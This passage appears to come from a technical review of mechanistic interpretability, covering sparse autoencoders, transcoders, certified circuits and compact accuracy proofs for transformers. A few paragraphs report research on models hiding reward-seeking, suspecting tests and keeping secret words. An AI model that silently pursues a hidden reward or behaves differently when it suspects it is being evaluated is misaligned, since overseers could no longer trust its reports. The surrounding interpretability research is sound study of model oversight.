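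They also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This reply works for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, but it is less help to someone who wants to know how the model reached an answer, which is the usual reason for studying a model's internals.

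### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Another problem with circuits made of neurons is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a replacement network whose units are easier to label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes the two main kinds of replacement network.

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h from one layer of a model and tries to rebuild them:

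features = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

rebuilt h = W_dec × features + b_dec

Here φ is an activation function such as ReLU, and training sets the weights W and biases b. There are far more features than activations, but training allows only a few features to be active at once. Each feature has a direction, a list of numbers in W_dec, and the rebuilt activations are a weighted sum of the active features' directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as a legal citation or a percentage sign.

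A transcoder uses the same equations as a sparse autoencoder but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its features therefore stand in for a step of the computation, while a sparse autoencoder's features only describe the state at one point. Researchers can trace circuits through transcoder features, but these circuits belong to the replacement network and explain the original model only as far as the two agree. Ladner and Althoff also computed certified limits on the disagreement.

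A replacement network can have tens of thousands of features or more, so language models usually write the labels. A program collects passages that activate a feature strongly, marks the tokens responsible, and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. Another language model then scores the label. In "detection" scoring, it reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlighting fits the label. An older method, which takes more compute, has the model predict the activation on every token and compares the predictions with the real values.

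All three scores measure how well the label predicts when the feature is active, not what the feature does to the model's output. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can score well by naming something that merely tends to occur with what activates the feature, and then fail on different text.

Language models can also describe entire circuits, but they may be recalling what they have read. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads in the IOI circuit but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and Berkeley. A correct description of a famous circuit is therefore poor evidence that an AI system can discover circuits.

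### Good labels for an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to the randomization test for heat maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and scored the labels of 100 features from each autoencoder.

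In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. Scores fell to near chance in a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared, which showed that the scoring method was working.

A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still turns the same token into similar activations. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a particular word, and the label "the word 'often'" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, features mostly responded to one token or a few.

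The labels are not wrong, and trained models do have features that random ones lack. But an average label score cannot show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Showing this also requires a comparison with a random network or a measure like the spread over tokens.

### Different features from the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of two autoencoders, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both closely matched its partner's.

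Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Those trained on the smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features, shared 42%. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

Features shared by more autoencoders had better label scores on average, but some unshared features also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run can therefore miss features that a person would find meaningful.

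Different sets of directions can describe the same activations equally well. For example, (2, 2) is 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), and also 2 × (1, 1). The directions an autoencoder learns depend partly on its initial weights.

Overlap rose with longer training and fell as the number of features grew. Autoencoders that use ReLU and a penalty on activity overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies of small ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

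Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. This undermines one of the more ambitious hopes for the method, which was to list every feature in a model and check that none leads it to lie. It does much less to weaken a claim about a single feature when researchers have tested the claim by changing that feature.

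### Predictions that could have failed

An explanation can make a testable prediction without being unique or complete. The IOI circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, so a prompt that repeats both names should confuse GPT-2. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone was not the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on these prompts.

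Šekrst and Geld, who are critical of many explanations, use an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 as their benchmark. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and a transcoder feature for Texas becomes active as it does so. When researchers suppressed this feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features belong to the transcoder, but the answer came from the original model, so a badly mistaken transcoder would probably have failed the test. The experiment rules out the idea that "Texas" is just a plausible label, though it cannot rule out every rival explanation.

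Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a prediction about a model's training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English, and its descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began and before any obvious clue in the prompt. They guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such data when they looked. The discovery supports their guess about the cause more than it supports any particular sentence in the descriptions. The method was still useful because it led them to a real fault in the data, even if many of the sentences it produces are false.

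In another test, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number while a hidden instruction showed that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers earned a penalty, and used the edit to change the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations. This is better evidence than the earlier rhyme experiment because the edit did not include an instruction to choose an odd number, while the rhyme edit contained the new rhyme word.

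### Activations put into words

It is harder to say how far such explanations can be trusted in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one possible problem, that the two halves of the autoencoder develop a private code that only looks like English. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

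But an explanation's meaning can help rebuild an activation without being true, which is the situation Šekrst and Geld warn about. False claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims. For example, an explanation might name the wrong Korean king and still convey that the text is about Korean history.

Šekrst and Geld raise a similar objection to the claim that these explanations reveal when Claude suspects a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with ordinary use, made prompts more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from this suspicion. Mentions of a test in the explanations rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would be the same if the model's internal state only tracked how artificial a prompt looks. Researchers may not need to distinguish that from suspicion to design more realistic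 tests, but they do need to if they want to say what the model believes.

Another objection, known as text inversion, is that a program trained on activations may reconstruct the nearby text and comment on that. Models trained to keep a secret word can be used to test this, because the word is not in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing autoencoders to 12 such models without retraining them, and the explanations named the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described the difference between each secret-keeping model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered most of the secret words. On the harder task of detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, its method beat a baseline without access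 to activations but not the best methods for comparing models.

The most careful test so far is by Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess the period of a book, the native language of an essay's writer or the age group of a blogger. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions included information that was in the model's activations but that it did not use when asked directly. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so these questions would reveal less about descriptions of its activations.

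Bazzani and Mossing also improved the method. They gave it activations from many layers and earlier tokens, and ended training with a short phase in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

With longer training, scores for identifying a book's period and for naming a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem peaked early and then declined, even as the rebuilt activations continued to improve. This directly supports Šekrst and Geld's point that a better reconstruction need not mean a better explanation.

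One test comes close to what people usually want from an explanation, because it checks whether a judge can tell from the explanation alone what caused an error. Qwen was given 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed the wrong mark and ran the model again, which showed directly whether the mark had caused the error. Neither their improvements nor training beyond the first 100 steps made the judge better at telling this from the explanation. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. They cite a study in which several methods for reading activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model.

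## Circuits and replacement networks with certified error

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the inputs used to test it. A verifier can instead bound the difference between the circuit's output and the network's across all inputs in a domain.

### The largest error of a small circuit

The circuit tested earlier on the small network keeps h1 and g1 and sets h2 and g2 to zero, which gives a margin of max(0, x1 − x2). Wherever x1 + x2 is zero or less, h2 and g2 are also zero in the full network, so the circuit's margin equals the network's. This region includes (0.5, −1) and (0, −0.5). It makes up 47.5% of the domain rather than half because x1 starts at −0.9 and x2 starts at −1. A researcher who tested only inputs from this region would measure no error.

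Where x1 + x2 is positive, h2 is on and the circuit's margin is too high. The size of the error depends on the second layer:

| Neurons in the full network | Circuit's margin minus network's margin | Largest value in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| g1 on, g2 off | 0.4(x1 + x2) | approaches 4/7 near (1, 3/7) |
| g1 off, g2 off | x1 − x2 | 4/7 at (1, 3/7) |
| g1 off, g2 on | 0.2(x1 + x2) | 0.4 at (1, 1) |

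The largest error is therefore 4/7, or about 0.57. At (1, 3/7) the circuit gives a margin of 4/7 and the network gives 0.

We can use this bound to correct the false rule that class 1 wins whenever x1 is larger than x2. The network's margin is never more than 4/7 below the circuit's, so class 1 wins whenever x1 − x2 is greater than 4/7. This new rule is true throughout the domain and covers about 60% of the area where class 1 wins.

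A smaller domain gives a smaller error. The circuit is exact within 0.2 of (0.5, −1), and its error is at most 0.2 within 0.5 of that point.

### Checking the network and the circuit together

Bounding the two outputs separately gives only a loose bound on their difference, because it does not use the fact that the network and the circuit receive the same input. Over the whole domain, the network's margin runs from −0.4 to 2 and the circuit's from 0 to 2. Both ranges are exact, but they show only that the margins differ by at most 2.4.

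Hadad and colleagues solve this by joining a copy of the circuit to the full network. This siamese encoding, as they call it, is one larger network that feeds the same input to both and outputs both sets of logits. An ordinary verifier can then bound the difference between them.

Differential verification instead tracks the difference between matching neurons layer by layer. In the small network, setting h2 to zero changes it by at most 2, which raises g1 by at most 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Setting g2 to zero lowers it by at most 0.2. The margin is 2(g1 − g2), so the error is at most 2 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 1.2. This is half the bound from separate ranges, and it needs no case splitting. Splitting into the cases in the table lowers the bound to 4/7.

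Outside interpretability, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses differential verification to prove that a pruned and retrained network still behaves like the original. A circuit whose missing components are set to zero is also a pruned network, but it has not been retrained. *SimCert* (2026), which compares networks with their compressed versions, warns that worst-case ranges can still become very wide by the output layer.

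### Robust to changes in the input and in the patch

Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees for a circuit C of a network N. The circuit is input-robust if

|C(z) − N(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of the chosen inputs.

Here δ is the tolerance, and the components outside the circuit have fixed values such as zero.

Patching robustness deals with the choice of values for the components outside the circuit, which had a large effect on the IOI circuit's score. The circuit runs on a chosen input x, while those components take the activations the network would give them on some other input z. The circuit is patching-robust if its output stays within δ of N(x) for every z in a continuous domain.

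At (0.5, −1), the small circuit's margin is 1.5 when h2 and g2 are zero, but falls to 0.3 when their values come from (1, 1). The patching error over the whole domain is therefore as large as 1.2. If the values can come only from inputs within 0.2 of (0.5, −1), the error is zero.

To certify patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues give the two copies separate inputs and add connections that carry activations from the full network into the circuit. With three copies, one query can check both guarantees.

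### Certified circuits in image networks

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN in experiments on four small vision networks. The components were neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors applied across an image) in the others. For each circuit, they took three images, all of the same class in the classification tasks. They went through the components from the last layer to the first, removing each one if the circuit still passed a test without it.

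They compared a sampling test with a certified test. The sampling test checks whether the circuit's logit for the correct class stays within δ of the network's on the three images. In the certified test, the verifier must prove this for every image within ε of any of the three. TaxiNet, the runway network, has a single numerical output, so both tests use that instead of a logit. Afterwards, the verifier checked the circuits from the sampling test over the same range of images.

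| Network | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust, as the method ensures. The percentages for sampled circuits exclude the 1 to 5% of cases in which the verifier timed out. Most sampled circuits failed on some input very close to the images used to find them, within a radius of only 0.015 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for MNIST.

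The sampling test is a weak baseline because it uses only three images, none of them perturbed. Searching for adversarial examples during discovery might have achieved part of the improvement with much less computation than verification. The comparison shows that agreement on a few images is poor evidence of agreement on nearby inputs, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement requires a proof.

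The guarantee also leaves room for the circuit to behave differently from the network. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correct class's logit can differ by up to 2 and the other logits are unconstrained, so a certified circuit could predict a different class. Hadad and colleagues also tested a stricter requirement on MNIST, that the circuit keep at least half of the network's original lead over the runner-up class. Under this test, 73% of sampled circuits were robust. They averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified circuits, so the sizes were no longer similar.

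Larger radii make the circuits less useful as explanations. At a radius of 0.05 on MNIST, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified circuits kept 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average. With so few neurons removed, a proof that the circuit behaves like the full network explains little.

Certifying patching robustness took longer, about 5,400 seconds per circuit on CIFAR-10, where the circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters. Excluding the 31% of cases that timed out, circuits found with zero patching were robust in 46.4% of cases and those found with mean patching in 33.3%.

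On MNIST, the certified circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for those found with zero patching. Halving the radius reduced them to 11.3, because activations from a nearly identical image carry almost the same information as the originals. If the patch could come only from the image itself, even an empty circuit would pass. A small patching-robust circuit may therefore mean that the patching domain was too narrow to remove much information.

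### Four meanings of "minimal"

Testing each feature once is enough to find a minimal sufficient feature set, because freeing more features never removes a counterexample. The same procedure may not find a minimal circuit, because removing a second component can cancel the damage from removing the first.

Suppose a network outputs v1 − v2 + v3, where v1 and v2 both equal max(0, x) and v3 equals x. For x between 0 and 1, the output is x. Removing any one component changes the output, so the deletion algorithm keeps all three. But v1 and v2 cancel out, so v3 alone gives the same output.

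Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality. An example adapted from their paper illustrates them. A network combines six components by XOR, so its output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The components are v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = (x1 XOR x2), and v6 = 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x2.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | All six: removing v1 breaks it, but removing v6 does not |
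| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v1, v2 and v3: removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which still works |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2 and v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The higher grades of minimality require more queries. For a network with 31 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about five queries, while finding a locally minimal one through repeated passes over the components may take up to 496.

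A single pass of 31 queries gives a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. The test in the XOR example is not monotonic, because v1 passes alone but fails when v2 is added.

Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring input and patching robustness together gives a monotonic test, under two conditions. The patching domain must contain the input domain, and the set of possible activations must be closed under mixing, meaning that if some components take their values from one input and the rest from another, a single input in the patching domain could have produced the same combination. They argue that adding a component to the circuit then only gives that component a value the patching guarantee already covered.

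Closure is hard to satisfy. In the small network, h1 is 2 at (1, −1) and h2 is 2 at (1, 1), but no input in the domain makes both equal to 2. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so mixing values across layers often gives an impossible combination. Without closure, the circuits in the experiments are still certified as robust, but the theorem doesn't show that they are subset-minimal.

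The same assumption supports a method for finding the smallest circuit. If removing component A breaks the full network, and so does removing B and C together, every working circuit must contain A and at least one of B and C, and so have at least two components. Hadad and colleagues searched for groups of up to three neurons whose removal breaks an MNIST network, which took thousands of queries per image. Some of the circuits found in a single pass matched the resulting lower bound on size.

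### A stable circuit can disagree with the model

"Certified" can also refer to how a circuit was found. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies that small changes to the example dataset would not change which components belong to the circuit. The method runs a discovery algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeps the components that the algorithm selects consistently.

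In their main vision experiments, each run drops each example with probability p = 0.6, and a component must have a selection probability above τ = 0.95. The number of changes to the dataset that the guarantee covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

Here r is 1. With 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing any one example would leave the decision about a certified component unchanged.

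The method works with any discovery algorithm and needs no verifier, so it scales to ResNet-101, a large image classifier, and to GPT-2 small. But it doesn't limit how much the circuit's output can differ from the model's. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, the full ResNet-101 got 7% right and the certified circuits got 94%, so the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 87% of the images.

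Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that the circuits capture the concept and leave out misleading cues. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a network that always named that class would have scored 100%. The circuits also do not explain why the model gets these photographs wrong.

### An exact circuit in a rebuilt language model

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to find exact circuits for two tasks in a model the size of GPT-2. The tasks were choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark and choosing between two types of closing bracket.

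Circuits that were perfect on the prompts used to select them repeatedly made mistakes on new ones. A bracket circuit got 247 of 256 new prompts right, and its successor, selected on more prompts, got 255 of 256. In the final round, a quotation-mark circuit with 17 connections got 511 of 512 right. A bracket circuit got all 512 right, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads.

Somani then changed the model to make a proof possible. He removed its normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and replaced two attention heads with short programs that use the tokens and their positions to determine where to attend. He then adjusted only the parameters of those heads. The resulting quotation-mark circuit has three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to one of the program heads, and from that head to the logits. A verifier confirmed that the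 circuit makes the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The verifier also proved that the choice stays the same if every activation just before the logits changes by up to 0.01.

Running the circuit on a fixed list of prompts would also show that its choices are right. The proof adds more for the changes in activations, which are infinite in number and so can't all be tested. The proof does not explain how the model chose quotation marks before Somani inserted the programs. When he disabled both original heads, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right, so it had another way to get the answer.

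### The gap between a layer and its replacement

Ladner and Althoff leave the language model as it is and certify the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that researchers use to interpret it. For a transcoder TC that imitates an MLP, they look for the smallest δ such that

every coordinate of MLP(H) − TC(H) lies between −δ and δ, for every activation vector H in a set.

For a sparse autoencoder, the difference is H − SAE(H).

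The set comes from paraphrases of a sentence. Ladner and Althoff run each version through the model and record the activations at a target word that all the versions share. They take the range of each coordinate, which gives a box containing all the recorded activations and everything between them. The weakest paraphrases replace a single word with a synonym, stronger ones replace all the content words before the target word, and the strongest have a language model rewrite the sentence.

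Before certifying anything, they searched the boxes for points that changed the 20 most active features as much as possible. They measured overlap as the number of features in both the original and new top 20, divided by the number in at least one of them. The table gives the average overlap across layers, where 1 means no change.

| Model | Replacement | One synonym | All synonyms | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
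| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

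An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stayed in the list, and 0.13 means about five. A more thorough search could find lower values. But a point in the box may not match the activations of any actual sentence, so the features may be more stable under real paraphrases than in the table.

Ladner and Althoff certify the gap by building a network that computes the difference between the layer and its replacement, much as Hadad and colleagues pair a model with a circuit. The main obstacle is size, since GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates but its replacement networks have 24,576 features. The verifier encloses each feature's activation function between straight lines and then multiplies the surrounding matrices together, which avoids building the full 24,576-dimensional set. For GPT-2 this reduces the computation by a factor of about 32. Verifying a typical sentence takes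 1.4 minutes per layer on a laptop graphics card.

For the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1, the certified gap was below 1 on average. Ladner and Althoff note that paraphrasing changes the model's own activations by similar amounts. The gap grew in later layers. Loose bounds are not the only reason, because the largest errors found by direct search also grew.

The method also works on the other models, but some activation functions make the bounds looser. Llama's autoencoder keeps only its 32 strongest features, so whether one feature is active depends on all the others. For rewritten sentences at layer 1, the verifier could prove almost none of the 131,072 features active or inactive. It still certified a median gap of 1.9, about ten times the largest error the search typically found.

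### Training for a smaller certified gap

Ladner and Althoff next retrained GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This cut the certified gap by roughly 90%. The average number of active features also fell from 74 to 14, which should make the explanations easier to read. However, the autoencoder became slightly worse at reconstructing the original sentences' activations.

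The remaining gap is large. Its median was about 50, while the median box extended only about 0.7 from its centre in any coordinate. For any one sentence, a replacement that ignored its input and always returned the centre of the box would have an error smaller than 50. The true error may be well below 50, but the certificate cannot show that the autoencoder follows the changes a paraphrase makes.

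The verifier can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20. It computes the lowest value the feature can take in the box and counts how many other features could reach that value. If fewer than 20 can, the feature is certain to stay. After retraining, only two or three of the original top 20 features passed this test.

If a paraphrase changes what the model computes, a faithful replacement network should show different features, so a change in features does not by itself make the replacement unfaithful. A replacement whose features never changed would have perfect overlap but explain nothing. The overlap is therefore informative only when the gap is also small.

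Ladner and Althoff attribute the low overlap after retraining mainly to the model, since the autoencoder now follows it more closely. They point out that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. This shows that the model is sensitive to wording, but comparing the features in the 79% of cases where the prediction stayed the same would be a more direct test. The retained features are also only those the verifier could prove stable, and others may be stable too.

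Two problems would remain even if the gap were small. An autoencoder with too few features may lack one for something important that the model represents, as Ladner and Althoff acknowledge. The bound also doesn't cover the features' English labels, so a feature could be stable but mislabeled.

### From one layer to the whole model

Each of these certificates covers one layer, with a box built from a sample of paraphrases. It does not prove that every input in a continuous set around the original sentence leads to activations inside that box. Ladner and Althoff plan to close this gap by chaining the layers together:

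1. Start with a box that contains the embeddings (the model's initial activations) for all the paraphrases.
2. Prove that the first block of the model maps everything in this box into the box used for the second block.
3. Do the same for each later block.
4. Certify the gap between each block's layer and its replacement over that block's box.

If every step succeeds, each layer's certificate applies to every input in the first box. The verifier never has to analyze the whole model in one query.

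This can fail in the small network used earlier, where the rectangle lets h1 range from 0.3 to 2 and h2 from 0 to 1. A certificate for the second layer that only allowed h1 up to 1.5 could not be combined with the first layer's, which allows h1 up to 2. A certificate for the whole rectangle could be combined with it, but would have to cover the impossible combination of h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 1, which made the simple bounds too loose.

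The boxes for GPT-2 are still too small to connect. At layer 6, they are about a fifth of the required size. Enlarging them makes the certified gap grow quickly, as a separate experiment at that layer shows. It used boxes with the same radius in every coordinate:

| Radius of the box | Median certified gap, original autoencoder | Median certified gap, retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
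| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the retrained autoencoder's certified gap by about 190. Ladner and Althoff suggest giving the verifier more time, enlarging the boxes where necessary, and retraining parts of the language model to make it less sensitive. Enlarging one box can force the later ones to grow too, so retraining the model may be unavoidable. The proof would then apply to the retrained model.

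A complete chain would also leave out the errors that build up when several replacements run together. Each certificate compares a layer with its replacement on the same input. If every layer is replaced, later replacements receive inputs that already contain errors. Suppose layer k can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor Lk, and its replacement has a certified gap δk. Then

error after layer k ≤ Lk × (error before layer k) + δk.

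If each layer doubled the error, a gap of 0.01 in the first of GPT-2's 12 layers could grow to about 20 after the last. A researcher who traces a circuit through transcoders in many layers needs a bound on this accumulated error as well as on each layer's gap.

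## Proofs of accuracy built from a mechanism

Researchers can also use an explanation to prove something about the network itself, such as how often it gives the right answer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues propose judging explanations this way in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A good account of how a network works should make it possible to prove high accuracy with little computation.

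The statement to prove is

average over all inputs of (1 if the network is right, 0 if it is wrong) ≥ b.

The proof has two parts. People first prove that a certain program never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives. A computer then runs the program on one network's weights, which gives a lower bound, b, on that network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run, and its tightness by b divided by the true accuracy.

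Two kinds of proof require no understanding of the network. One runs the network on every possible input, which gives its exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. The other states that its accuracy is at least 0%, which is always true and takes no computation. An explanation is useful if it lets us prove a high lower bound on accuracy with little computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to grade explanations found by any method, since a tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one.

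### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the idea on a task they call Max-of-K. Each input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the network should output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The researchers trained 151 small transformers from different random starting weights. Each transformer had a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

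They worked out the mechanism in one of the networks and confirmed it by measurement in all 151. The head attends more to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to, raising each number's logit in proportion to its share of attention.

In the list (59, 60, 59, 59), for example, 60 gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 59. Its share is 3.4/6.4, or 53%, and the three 59s split the other 47%. The network should answer 60, but only by a small margin, and lists whose largest number is well above the rest are much easier.

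The mechanism is approximate. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, which matters only in the roughly 0.01% of lists where all four numbers are that small. The order of the list slightly affects the output, as does a direct path by which the last number bypasses the head.

### From 16.8 million lists to 87,000 combinations

The brute-force proof runs the network on every list. A much shorter proof uses the fact that each number in the list contributes separately to the logits, weighted by attention.

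Suppose the network gets (5, 60, 12, 30) wrong. The contributions of the four numbers then add up in favour of some wrong answer. Either the 5 or the 12 contributes more to that answer, so replacing the other with a copy of it would leave the wrong answer ahead. The network would then also get (5, 60, 5, 30) or (12, 60, 12, 30) wrong. So if the network is right on both of those lists, it must be right on the original.

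The proof therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one filler. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each with a few options for how many times the numbers appear. The proof assumes the least favourable order for the list. It also multiplies the weight matrices together once and reuses the results, so each check takes little computation. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, here 64.

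A proof that runs in less than cubic time can't check every combination of three numbers, so it has to use more knowledge of the mechanism. For instance, the head attends only weakly to fillers far below the largest number, so the proof can group them and assume that each is copied as badly as the worst of them.

These proofs also bound different parts of the network separately, which can make the overall bound much lower than the true minimum. Suppose a margin is the sum of f and g, and both depend on y, which is 0 or 1. f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1. g is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, plus, in both cases, a small term that averages zero and can be as low as −1. The sum is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −1, gives a bound of only −1. To fix this, one can move the average of g for each value of y into f. Then f is always 10, what remains of g is at least −1,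 and the bound is 9.

The table gives the main results, averaged over the 151 networks. The costs are rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the averages | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path | 2^21 | 63.3% |
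| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less work than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The difference in work would grow with longer lists, because a fifth number would multiply the brute-force cases by 64, while the work for the cubic proof grows only with the square of the list's length. Gross and colleagues could run the brute-force proof only on lists of up to four numbers.

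A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers, so it is much weaker than a verified invariant for all lists. But the cubic proof counts lists on which the network must be right, so it also gives an invariant for those lists.

The 102 proof strategies were brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer quantities unexplained, measured by the number of free parameters someone would still need to fill in to describe the network completely. Brute force leaves about 2^30 of these, one for each of the 64 logits on each list, and the cubic proof leaves about 2^14.

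The bound also depended on how faithful the explanation was to the network. Some of the proofs replace the matrix that determines attention with its largest component, which represents "attend to larger numbers". For the same amount of computation, networks in which that component was more dominant got higher bounds. In the proof variant with the clearest trend, dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

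This supports using tightness as a measure of faithfulness, but the last four rows of the table show a limit. Those proofs take about the same amount of compute and concern the same networks, yet their bounds range from 70.2% to almost nothing, depending on how they handle the leftover errors. Some of the better techniques use knowledge of the mechanism, such as which parts vary little, while others only improve the algebra. A good explanation may therefore still give a poor bound if the proof is clumsy.

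Gross and colleagues also admit that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks. They could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and still had to multiply out its matrices in full.

### Why small errors swamp a short proof

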